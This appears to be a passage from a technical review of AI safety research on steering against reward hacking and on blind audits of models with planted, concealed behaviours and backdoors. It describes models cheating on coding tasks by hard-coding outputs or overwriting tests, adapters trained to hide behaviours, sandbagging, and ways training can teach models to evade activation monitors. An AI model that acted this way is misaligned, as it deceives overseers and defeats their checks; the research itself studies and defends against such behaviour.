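A cap leaves most activations alone and acts only on those that go too far in one direction. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tested caps on Qwen3.5-27B, which worked on programming tasks for up to 120 turns each. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark with corrupted tests that a program can pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. To find a "hacking" direction v, Meek and colleagues contrasted passages where the model decides to cheat with passages where it decides not to. At each token of the model's reasoning, the cap measures p = v·h and removes anything above a threshold τ:

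h → h − max(0, p − τ) v

If the threshold is 1, a token with p = 3 moves back by 2 units and a token with p = 0.5 doesn't move, while ordinary steering shifts both by the same amount. Meek and colleagues also trained a second direction by gradient descent to make honest sentences more likely and cheating ones less likely. The table gives some of their results. The last column covers the original tasks, which have correct tests, and shows whether the edit damaged the model's ability to program.

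| Method | Cheated (%) | Submitted an honest attempt (%) | Solved the original task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Cap at 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Cap at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Cap at −12 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Shift of −2 at every token | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| Shift of −6 at every token | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Trained direction, cap at −12 | 0 | 75 | 65 |
| Trained direction, shift of 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |
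| Written rules against cheating | 2 | 78 | 77 |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, so the 90% interval around a solve rate of 75% is 65% to 83%. The fall in cheating is clear, but the differences in solve rate could be due to chance.

The case for capping is that it disturbs the model less than shifting every token does, and Meek and colleagues report that result. They measure the size of a push relative to how much the model's activations normally vary in that direction, then average over all tokens, counting those the cap leaves alone as zero. The advantage isn't guaranteed for every setting. A cap at −8 moves a token by more than 2 units whenever its p is above −6, whereas the mildest shift moves every token by exactly 2 and left just as little cheating. They also measured pushes in only five runs per setting.

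Using the hacking direction to push the model away from hacking also pushes it toward finishing, because the passages where it declines to cheat tend to come just before it submits its work. Finishing is the right response on an impossible task, and the solve rates show no clear harm on ordinary tasks. On other work, the push might make a model give up early.

Written rules reduced cheating about as much as the caps did, but adding one sentence that told the model to ignore such rules undid most of the benefit. Meek and colleagues conclude that edits to activations are more robust. This is plausible but untested, because they didn't give the steered models the same sentence.

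A cap also relies on the assumption that more activation in the hacking direction means more cheating. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, found a case where this fails. They trained LoRA adapters on different mixtures of harmless and reward-hacking examples, then had the models play a text game with tempting extra actions such as "choose easy grader". The adapter trained only on hacking examples had the highest average score on their activation monitor, 0.97 out of 1, but took an exploiting action in only 2% of its decisions. An adapter trained on an even mixture scored 0.89 and took one in 45% of its decisions. Part of the reason may be that the monitor was trained to separate the pure hacking adapter from the harmless one, with no mixtures in its training data.

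Wilhelm and Kao found that steering against the hacking direction reduced exploitation for some of the mixed adapters, most strongly when they applied it all the time. Steering that switched on only above a threshold, as a cap does, had less consistent effects.

### Training against the unedited model's outputs

Budgets and caps restrict an edit whose direction is already set, but a penalty during training can affect which edits the controller learns. Ferrao and colleagues did not test a KL penalty on their adapters, but *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test.

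Their controller is a network of 107 million parameters that reads the frozen model's activations on a question and produces 16 vectors. The system inserts these after the question as if they were extra tokens. This differs from adding an edit to an existing activation, but it has a similar reach, since everything the model computes afterwards can depend on the inserted vectors. In the first stage of training, the vectors learn to have the same effect as the opening steps of a written solution. A second term in the loss penalises changes from the base model:

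penalty = average over tokens of KL(p_base ‖ p_composite)

To compute it, the system has the composite write an answer, then runs the base model over that text with and without the vectors and compares the two sets of next-token probabilities at every position. Because p_base comes first, the value is high when the composite gives a very low probability to a token to which the base model assigns a high probability.

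The text used for this comparison matters a great deal. Tire and colleagues varied only that text when they trained versions of the controller for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

| Text on which training compares the two | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Accuracy on other mathematics tests (%) | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without a controller | 77.6 | 74.6 | 273 |
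| No penalty | 42.9 | 54.5 | 80 |
| Reference solutions | 74.0 | 69.1 | 240 |
| Answers by the base model | 76.2 | 76.2 | 309 |
| Answers by the composite | 78.8 | 75.5 | 246 |

Without the penalty, answers shrank to 80 tokens and accuracy on GSM8K nearly halved. Judged by length alone, the model would have seemed more efficient. Using reference solutions prevented the collapse but still left the composite worse than the base model. Like Ferrao and colleagues' loss, a penalty measured on text the composite didn't write can't detect mistakes that appear only when the composite generates its own text.

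Using the composite's own answers for the comparison gave the best result on GSM8K, 1.2 points above the base model. However, that lead comes from one training run, and accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs of this kind. The collapse without a penalty is far too large to be explained by this variation. The main drawback is extra computation during training, because the composite has to generate new answers for the comparison and the base model has to process them again.

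In the second stage of training, answers on GSM8K shortened further, from 246 tokens to 145, while average accuracy over three runs rose from 78.0% to 79.7%. This stage rewards correct answers, but its loss does not include the penalty, so the controller never had to balance the penalty against a reward. A correct final answer is also hard to fake, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty would restrain a controller trained on a judge's opinion.

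### Adjusting the strength from measured error

A fixed strength may be too weak for one set of inputs and too strong for another. Zhang tested a system that measures the result and corrects the strength. The places and directions of the edits stay fixed, and a single multiplier γ makes the whole edit stronger or weaker. After each attempt, the system computes

error = target − M(γ)

where M(γ) is the average of some score over a batch of inputs, and then adjusts γ. For multiple-choice questions, the score was the gap between the model's score for the correct option and its average score for the wrong ones. An attempt succeeded if it finished within 0.3 of the target.

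The results depended heavily on where the edit directions came from. When Zhang computed them from each test question and a version of it with the correct option moved, the best method reached 46 of 48 targets on humanities questions and 47 of 48 on science and technology questions. With directions averaged over training questions, it reached 8 and 7. The unedited model already met 6 and 3, so feedback added very little with the averaged directions. Moving the correct option requires the correct answer, which isn't available to a controller in ordinary use.

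One reason for the poor results is that strengthening an edit along a fixed direction could either raise or lower the score. On the science and technology questions, increasing γ raised the score steadily in four of eight runs and lowered it steadily in the other four. A developer would therefore have to measure the result to know whether a stronger edit helped.

Zhang also measured how much the edits changed answers to 32 other prompts. For the multiple-choice edits built from each question, the average KL was between 0.11 and 0.58, depending on the method and subject, against a limit of 0.001. The full method includes a limit on the size of the edit and a penalty for side effects, but these experiments used neither. They show that feedback can hit a target when the directions are good, but not what it would take to do so while leaving other behaviour unchanged.

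Feedback controls only the score it measures, so if that score is a flawed proxy, the system will tune the edit to the flaw. The feedback also works on a batch average, which can reach the target while individual answers remain far from it.

### Run-time correction and the training signal

Unlike these limits, the method Wu and Tang (2026) tested in *From Rebound to Remedy* changes the reward. They trained two language models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and a Llama model (3 billion), on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that runs the tests. Training updated the models' own weights rather than a separate controller, but a developer could change a controller's reward in the same way.

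The cheating came in phases. At first the models rewrote the tests badly, leaving in checks that their own programs failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly for about 15 steps, rarely succeeded, and returned to cheating with tests that only printed a message. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but the Llama model still went back to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count toward each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. How much a model cheats therefore depends partly on how hard it is to earn the reward honestly.

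Wu and Tang's remedy, Advantage Modification, uses a direction for taking shortcuts, which they found from 60 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. For each group of 16 answers to a problem, the method measures how far each answer's activations point in this direction. Call the result z, in standard deviations above the group's average. If z is positive, the reward r becomes

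r′ = r × (1 − w / (1 + e⁻ᶻ))

and otherwise it stays the same. Training then reinforces the answers with above-average rewards. With w = 1, an answer with z = 1 and the full reward of 3.5 keeps 0.94. With w = 2 its reward becomes −1.6. This may explain why Phi-4-mini's cheating rate fell from 84% to 25% between the two settings, since only the second makes a suspicious answer worse than one that earns nothing.

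In the table, cheating rates come from tests where the trained models could still overwrite the checks, and solve rates from tests where they couldn't.

| Condition during training | Phi-4-mini: cheated / solved (%) | Llama: cheated / solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests open to overwriting, no remedy | 99.9 / 1.2 | 78.9 / 1.9 |
| Shortcut direction removed as the model writes | 72.3 / 6.1 | 53.4 / 3.0 |
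| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6 / 8.1 | 23.6 / 4.3 |
| Advantage Modification, w = 2 | 24.9 / 12.0 | 15.1 / 5.1 |
| Tests protected | 2.5 / 15.2 | 1.9 / 6.8 |

Removing the shortcut direction is much the same as capping it at zero, yet it worked far less well than Meek and colleagues' caps. A likely reason is that Meek and colleagues edited a model that had finished training, while Wu and Tang applied their edit during training, when the weights could still change in ways that let the model cheat without the blocked direction. This explanation remains a guess, because the two studies also used different models, tasks and directions, and Wu and Tang didn't try their edit on a finished model.

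For a composite, the choice between capping the controller's effects and changing its reward depends partly on who has access to the controller's training. Someone who receives a finished controller can cap its effects without retraining it and can remove the cap later, but the controller keeps its tendency to cheat. Changing the reward can prevent the controller from learning to cheat, but only its developer can do that, and the result depends on how well the monitor recognises cheating.

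Using a monitor in training also rewards the model for evading it. Under Advantage Modification, a cheating answer with a below-average shortcut score keeps its full reward, so training favours cheats that the monitor misses. Meek and colleagues advise against training on safety monitors because capable models can learn to disguise their activations. In experiments with a similar loophole, monitors lost accuracy during the training runs that ended in cheating, though there were few such runs and some of the loss may have had other causes. A controller can evade the monitor even more easily if the monitor reads activations after the edit. A second monitor, kept out of training, would help reveal such evasion.

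Protecting the tests worked better than any of the remedies. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than intervening on its activations. Restricting permissions isn't an option, however, when the flaw is in how a judge scores outputs rather than in a file the model can overwrite.

### Small edits that serve the wrong reward

A composite can stay within a strict limit and still do what a bad reward encourages. Suppose the base model answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability 0.99. An edit that cuts this to 0.01 on a question has a KL of about 4.5 on that question. If the limit is an average KL of 0.1, a controller whose edit depends on the input can reverse the answers to about 2% of questions and leave the rest unchanged. If the judge that supplies the reward prefers a flattering falsehood on those questions, training will favour reversing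 those answers.

A random sample of 30 questions would miss every reversed answer about half the time. Cutting the budget to 0.01 reduces the harm to one reversed answer in 450, but a random sample of the same size would miss that answer more than 90% of the time.

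## Blind audits that compare the model with and without the adapter

With a composite, an auditor can do more than sample answers, because the base model is usually available too. The auditor can run the same text with the controller on and off and study the difference directly. It can take any of these forms:

output difference = log p_composite(token) − log p_base(token)

activation difference: δ = h_composite − h_base

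weight difference: ΔW = W_composite − W_base

The weight difference, ΔW, doesn't depend on the text the auditor chooses, as differences in outputs and activations do, so it can contain evidence of a behaviour that none of the auditor's prompts would trigger. Merging a LoRA adapter into the weights doesn't hide it, since anyone with the original weights can subtract them from the merged ones. But if a controller edits only activations, the base model's weights don't change and ΔW is zero.

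This kind of comparison cannot reveal a fault that the controller left unchanged. If the base model already flatters its users and the controller doesn't affect this, the model will flatter them equally with and without the adapter, so the comparison will show no difference.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms for blind audits from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain situations, such as giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

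The researchers planted each behaviour with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, using two kinds of training data. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented reports about tests in which an assistant called PRISM-4 had behaved this way. During the audits, a system prompt identified every model as PRISM-4.

Many of these models described their behaviour when asked, which would make an audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected answers in which the models revealed their behaviour, had a language model remove the revealing parts, and trained a second adapter on the results. They trained half the models only to imitate the rewritten answers, and the other half with KTO, which also penalises the original answers and hid the behaviours better. They then added the two adapters' weights together, so the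 difference from the base model contains both the behaviour and its concealment.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model compared the guesses with the actual behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Each condition had 16 runs per model, for a total of 896 audits.

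The scoring is generous because nine wrong guesses out of ten don't lower the score. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten guesses. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3 |
| Summaries from an automated behaviour test | 30.9 |
| Many forced openings for answers | 51.6 |
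| Many samples of text written as the user | 53.2 |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0 |

For the techniques in the last three rows, a separate language model wrote a varied set of inputs and ran the target on all of them. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for these techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. The success rate also depended on how the behaviour was planted and hidden. Averaged across tools, the rate ranged from 51.3% for document-trained models without KTO to 22.2% for transcript-trained models with KTO.

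Useful evidence doesn't guarantee a successful audit. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering models toward honesty hurt the audits because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

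None of these tools compares the target with the Llama model it came from. Since AuditBench's release, several groups have used its models to test methods that make this comparison.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

The best-documented comparison method, the Activation Difference Lens, predates AuditBench. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, October 2025) introduced it, based on the observation that a model trained on one subject carries traces of that subject even when it processes text about something else.

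The method begins with 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. The auditor runs the first five tokens of each through the original model and the altered one, records the activations at the middle layer, and averages the difference at each position j:

δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of (h_altered,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

Five tokens contain very little information, so a large average difference at this point suggests that training has added a nearly constant shift, much like a steering vector.

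Minder and colleagues translate this push into words in two ways. In the first, called Patchscope, they give the model a prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat", and insert a multiple of δ̄ⱼ at the last token. The model then tends to predict a word that matches what the vector represents. In the second, they add δ̄ⱼ as a steering vector at every token while the altered model answers 20 ordinary requests. An automatic search finds the greatest strength at which the answers stay coherent, and steering at that strength exaggerates whatever the training added.

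Tests of the method covered 33 altered models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts and others gave reckless advice. One had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences that never mention them, an effect called subliminal learning. An agent based on GPT-5 studied the results and described what each model had learned. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had identified the right general subject and 4 or more meant it had also found specific details.

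| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Score of 2 or more (%) | Score of 4 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39 | 1 |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |

Each prompt went to both the original and the altered model, so even the agent in the first row could compare their answers. The agent learned much more from the activation differences than from 50 pairs of answers. The best agent still produced detailed findings (a score of 4 or more) on fewer than a third of the models.

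### An audit from start to finding

One of the 33 models was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on risky financial advice that had also made it misaligned on other subjects. The auditing agent did not know any of this.

The procedure ran both versions of the model on web text unrelated to the training data and averaged the differences. Patchscope gave "stocks" as the most likely word, with a probability of 6.4%. "Options", "investments" and "high" were also in the top five. These results pointed to finance but gave no information about the quality of the advice.

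Steering made the fault easier to see. When Minder and colleagues asked for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model instead recommended tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks. The agent concluded from such evidence that the training data promoted speculative investing with a bias toward high-risk strategies, and that the model recommended extreme risks even when the question had nothing to do with money. The grader gave this description the full 5 points.

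The case went unusually well. Six of the 33 models had learned to give various kinds of reckless advice, and the activation differences alone reliably exposed the problem in only three of them. An audit of a small Gemma model trained on false facts about baking cakes was less complete. Patchscope returned "Culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". The agent described training in technical cookery, which captured the subject but few of the false facts, and earned 3 points.

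Knowing an adapter's subject still helps an overseer decide what to test. An overseer who learns that the adapter has something to do with baking can ask a few hundred questions about baking and check the answers.

### Keeping only the strongest part of the weight change

In AuditBench, the weight difference combines a behaviour with training to hide it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a way to keep the behaviour and discard much of the concealment. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

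ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input points along a direction v and adds a multiple of another direction, u, to the output. The singular value σ gives its strength, and the parts run from strongest to weakest. A quantity called the stable rank measures how far the strongest part dominates:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values of 4, 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 21/16, or about 1.3. Most of the matrices in the AuditBench adapters had a stable rank between 1 and 2, although the adapters had room for dozens of strong directions. The method's developers guessed that the strongest part carried the planted behaviour and the weaker parts concealed it.

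They therefore kept only the first part of every matrix, attached the result to the base model and gave the combined model 15 prompts that invite a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In one case, the hidden behaviour was treating Anthropic researchers specially. With the full adapter, the model said it sometimes hedged too much, whereas with the truncated adapter it said it might be too agreeable toward people with certain professional affiliations. AuditBench's own investigator rarely found this behaviour through chat alone.

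In the first tests, truncation succeeded 85–98% of the time on document-trained models but only 18–38% on transcript-trained ones. The document result is far above the 58% that AuditBench's best tool achieved overall. Some of that gap may come from the investigator model, since GPT-5 is stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5.

Transcripts may be harder for two reasons. First, document training gives the model a written description of its behaviour, which it can later repeat. Even before the training against confession, document-trained models described their behaviour 59% of the time and transcript-trained models only 10.5%. At best, truncation restores the model to that earlier state, so asking for confessions won't help much if the model could never describe the behaviour. Second, the transcript adapters tend to have higher stable ranks, which may mean that behaviour and concealment don't separate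 cleanly. Giving the truncated models ordinary tasks, instead of asking about their quirks, would help distinguish these explanations.

Truncation works less well when an adapter teaches many behaviours at once. The developers tried it on a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for numbers with a decimal place. When they kept one part of each matrix, the investigator identified none of the biases. With two parts, it identified three biases. With three parts, it again identified three and, for the first time, suggested that reward models were involved.

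Reading the strongest directions as words avoids running the truncated model, but the words reveal little about a particular adapter. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on three adapters for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words were the top match for some direction in some layer. There are so many directions to search that nearly any word from the game will match one of them.

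Switching off whole groups of weights was more informative. One adapter had learned to follow a rule while playing. With only the changes to the MLPs, the model won 92% of its games and followed the rule in 92%. With only the changes to attention, it still won 77% but followed the rule in 7%. An auditor could use this kind of test to find which part of an adapter produces a suspicious habit, but would have to notice the habit first.

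*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also tests adversarial decoding, a method that needs only output probabilities. It favours tokens that the altered model makes more likely than a reference model does. If the altered model gives a word a probability of 0.1% and the reference gives it 0.001%, ordinary sampling would almost never produce the word, but adversarial decoding would favour it because the altered model makes it a hundred times more likely. The method matched truncation's performance on AuditBench. It can also work without the base model, using a safety-prompted model as the reference.

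### Language models that read adapters

Truncation still requires someone to question the model. *LoRAcles* skips this step by training a language model to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them.

Training a model to read adapters requires many adapters with known contents. The researchers make these by training each adapter on a small set of ordinary documents, then train the reader to answer questions about those documents from the adapter's weights alone. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, because the researchers know which documents each adapter learned from. The reader's performance rose smoothly as the number of training adapters grew to 100,000, although the researchers say that going further may require changes to the method.

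The readers achieved the best results on AuditBench at the time, even though their training adapters contained ordinary text instead of planted behaviours. They also detected subliminal learning and were the first tool to have some success at describing a backdoor's trigger. Reading weights suits backdoors because the auditor doesn't have to know the trigger, and the altered model may behave normally without it. But the readers sometimes give made-up answers, and they currently report only the most prominent changes. If an adapter mainly teaches a writing style but also adds a rare harmful habit, the readers could therefore describe only the style.

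### Comparing neurons one by one

A more direct way to examine weights is to compare each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. An MLP neuron computes a number from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore works like a built-in steering vector that switches on in certain contexts.

Researchers have usually avoided single neurons because many of them activate on unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic argue that a neuron can still have a consistent effect on the output. One neuron in a Llama model activates both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at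 once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, applied the comparison to models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. They located neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that find the behaviours from the weights. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This fits the theory that a controller's behaviour comes from what the base model can already do. It also means auditors can interpret a changed neuron partly from what it did before fine-tuning.

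Models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity showed a similar result. Most of the training methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so an auditor who relied on the altered model's answers would think the knowledge was gone.

### Turning activations into text

A vector from any of these comparisons still needs interpreting, and a few likely words may not be enough. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models to turn an activation into a short written description. The first, the verbalizer, reads an activation h and writes the description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that text and has to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

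‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

Both start as copies of the model under study and at first produce nonsense, so the researchers first train them on summaries of the text that each activation came from. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation well. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

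This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some are partly invented. For example, the description for a text about Korean royal records might name a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any important conclusion with another method.

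One such check uses the reconstructor as a controller that, like HyperSteer, produces an edit from text. Before a Claude model wrote the second line of a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and adjusted related words to match. They then rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. When the edit was strong enough, it succeeded about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The plan in the description therefore had some connection to what the model wrote.

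The blind audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model was first trained on invented documents about a study of 52 biases shared by reward models, then trained to act on 47 of them and conceal the reason. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, so noticing some odd habits was not enough.

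In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe and got one that included chocolate for no good reason. It then read descriptions of activations throughout the answer, and several of these descriptions mentioned known biases of reward models. The agent could succeed without access to the model's training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition.

The method worked less well at a later layer, where the descriptions mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor who picked that layer would have missed the main finding. The method also didn't help the agent find significantly more of the odd habits. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, it often found the invented study almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing.

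Each of these descriptions covers one activation, not a difference between two models. In a composite, an auditor could compare descriptions of the activations before and after an edit, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't test this. A verbalizer trained only on the base model might also describe an edited activation badly, because the edit can produce vectors unlike any in its training data.

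### Do planted behaviours leave unusually clear traces?

Most of these audits test planted behaviours, so they may exaggerate how well the methods work elsewhere. A model trained on 40,000 documents about one subject may carry much clearer traces than one that developed an unwanted behaviour during varied training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this possible weakness in AuditBench, and Minder and colleagues provide most of the evidence for it.

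They first tested whether the traces come from overfitting. While an altered model read its training documents, they replaced the part of its activations along δ̄ with the original model's value. Its predictions got worse, so the constant push along δ̄ had helped it predict those documents. On ordinary web text, the same replacement improved the predictions of two of the three models. Training had apparently taught these models to act as though every text were about the same subject.

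Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even with only one ordinary sample for every ten documents. With equal amounts, the auditing agents no longer averaged above 2 points out of 5. The models also learned the false facts less firmly, most clearly a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. That loss was much smaller in the other models, so a developer can hide most of the trace while keeping most of the trained behaviour.

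Broader training also left weaker traces. Minder and colleagues found little or nothing in models trained for general conversation, and partial traces in models adapted to a specialist field. AuditBench's transcript-trained models fit this pattern, since they are hard to audit and half of their training conversations were ordinary. Their weaker ability to describe themselves may also contribute to the difficulty.

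The objection therefore holds for broadly trained models, but it is weaker for composites because many real controllers are narrow. A developer may train one only to change the tone of answers or to solve mathematics problems. The five strongest adjustments made by Ferrao and colleagues' adapter were the same for three unrelated questions, and averaging should reveal this kind of constant adjustment.

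A KL penalty that protects ordinary answers could also make such a push harder to find in this audit. If the penalty covers unrelated text, it trains the controller to change little there, and auditors using the Activation Difference Lens look for traces in that same text. Soligo and colleagues used such a penalty to confine bad medical advice to medicine. Comparing weights might still reveal a fault this narrow.

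### When the edit changes with every input

All the audits above examined models whose weights were the same for every input. A LoRA adapter's weight change, ΔW, is also fixed, although its effect on an activation, ΔW h, depends on the input. HyperSteer, FLAS and Ferrao and colleagues' adapter edit only activations, so there is no fixed ΔW to truncate or give to a LoRAcle.

Some systems built from ordinary adapters have a similar problem. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) keeps a library of LoRA adapters and, at each place where they attach, combines the ones that best match the current input. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model can have 64 such places. If the library held 20 adapters and the system chose two each time, there would be 190 pairs at every place. An auditor could truncate each adapter separately but couldn't test every combination.

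An auditor can still get activation differences for these controllers by logging each edit g(h), but averaging the edits can hide the ones that matter most. Suppose a controller makes a harmful edit of length 10 on 1% of tokens and a harmless style edit of length 1 on all of them. The harmful edit contributes a length of only 0.1 to the average, a tenth of the style edit's contribution.

The auditor could avoid this by grouping the logged edits by direction before averaging, or by examining the largest ones first. A rare edit would then form its own group, and Patchscope or a steering test could help interpret it. This adaptation is straightforward, but the auditor would need to test its accuracy on controllers with known faults.

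| Method | Tested on | Use when the edit changes with every input |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Fine-tuned models | Possible, but rare edits shrink in the average |
| Singular-value truncation | LoRA adapters | Not directly, since no fixed weight difference exists |
| LoRAcles | LoRA adapters, some full fine-tunes | Would need a reader trained on that kind of controller |
| Neuron comparison | Fine-tuned models | Only through neurons' activity, since their weights don't change |
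| Adversarial decoding | AuditBench models | Possible without changes, with the controller off as the reference |
| Natural Language Autoencoders | Claude models, including one with a hidden objective | Possible, but descriptions of edited activations may be less reliable |

Adversarial decoding carries over most easily, because it needs only the next-token probabilities with the controller on and off. But like the log of edits, it depends on the text the auditor supplies. If a controller acts only on questions about one medicine, and no test prompt mentions that medicine, the outputs and activations will be identical with and without the controller.

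## Blind audits that train the model to report its own changes

An auditor could also ask the altered model what its training changed, but the answers are often wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B, the model AuditBench is built on, gives unreliable answers about itself, both as released and after fine-tuning with a known hidden objective. Several groups have therefore trained adapters to make such answers more accurate. With these adapters, the altered model still answers the questions itself, whereas LoRAcles give an adapter's weights to a separate reader.

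### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They fine-tune many copies of a base model, M₁ to Mₙ, each with a change they have chosen. They then train a single LoRA adapter, A, across all the copies. For copy i, the training data contain a question qᵢ and the correct answer yᵢ, and training minimises

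loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ + A)

Here Mᵢ + A is copy i with the adapter attached, and only A changes during training. Every copy gets the same question, for example "What topic have you been trained on?", so the adapter can lower the loss only by using what differs between the copies.

In the main test, each copy had a hidden topic. For example, one copy brought up basketball in its answers only when the user's message began with "Your SEP code is" followed by the right three digits. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 with new topics. They also tested it on copies with a different trigger, an invisible character in the user's message. A language model judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

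| Method | Code at the start | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the copy directly | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Guessing from 20 ordinary answers | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

None of the auditor's questions contained the trigger, so the method found behaviours that ordinary testing would almost always miss.

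The method couldn't find the triggers themselves. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic, and these got 0 of 100 right for each of five base models, which is no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model only has to set off some version of the behaviour to name a topic, but has to work backwards through whatever detects the code to name the code. They call this explanation partly speculative.

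The adapters also failed on other kinds of change. For a second task, Goel and colleagues trained each copy on 100 invented news stories that shared a headline, and trained a new adapter to recover the headline. That adapter scored 4.22 on its own task but only 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. Asking the copies directly scored 1.21 on topics and 1.00 on headlines, about the same as using the mismatched adapters. An auditor would therefore need to know what kind of change to expect, which defeats much of the purpose of a blind audit. Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to a training set that was too small and not varied enough.

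### Training on 682 altered models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger base model and a more varied training set. They fine-tuned 682 models on behaviours in eight categories, mostly starting from Llama 3.3 70B in the main experiments.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password |
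| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, with other quirks as distractions |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |

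An introspection adapter works with two other sets of weights, those of the base model M and those of an adapter Δᵢ that carries one of the planted behaviours. Training minimises

loss(A) = −average of log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

where x is a general question, such as whether the model has unusual habits on certain prompts, and y describes the planted behaviour in the first person. M and Δᵢ stay fixed while training adjusts A.

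A second stage tries to reduce invented answers. Shenoy and colleagues hold back 10% of the behaviours, have the adapter answer questions about models with those behaviours, and ask a judge to score each answer from 1 to 10 against the known behaviour. They pair each preferred answer, which must score at least 7, with a rejected answer that scores at least 2 points lower. They also add the true description as a preferred answer and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as rejected ones. They then train the adapter with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. This stage improved accuracy on models similar to those in training, and improved it more on AuditBench.

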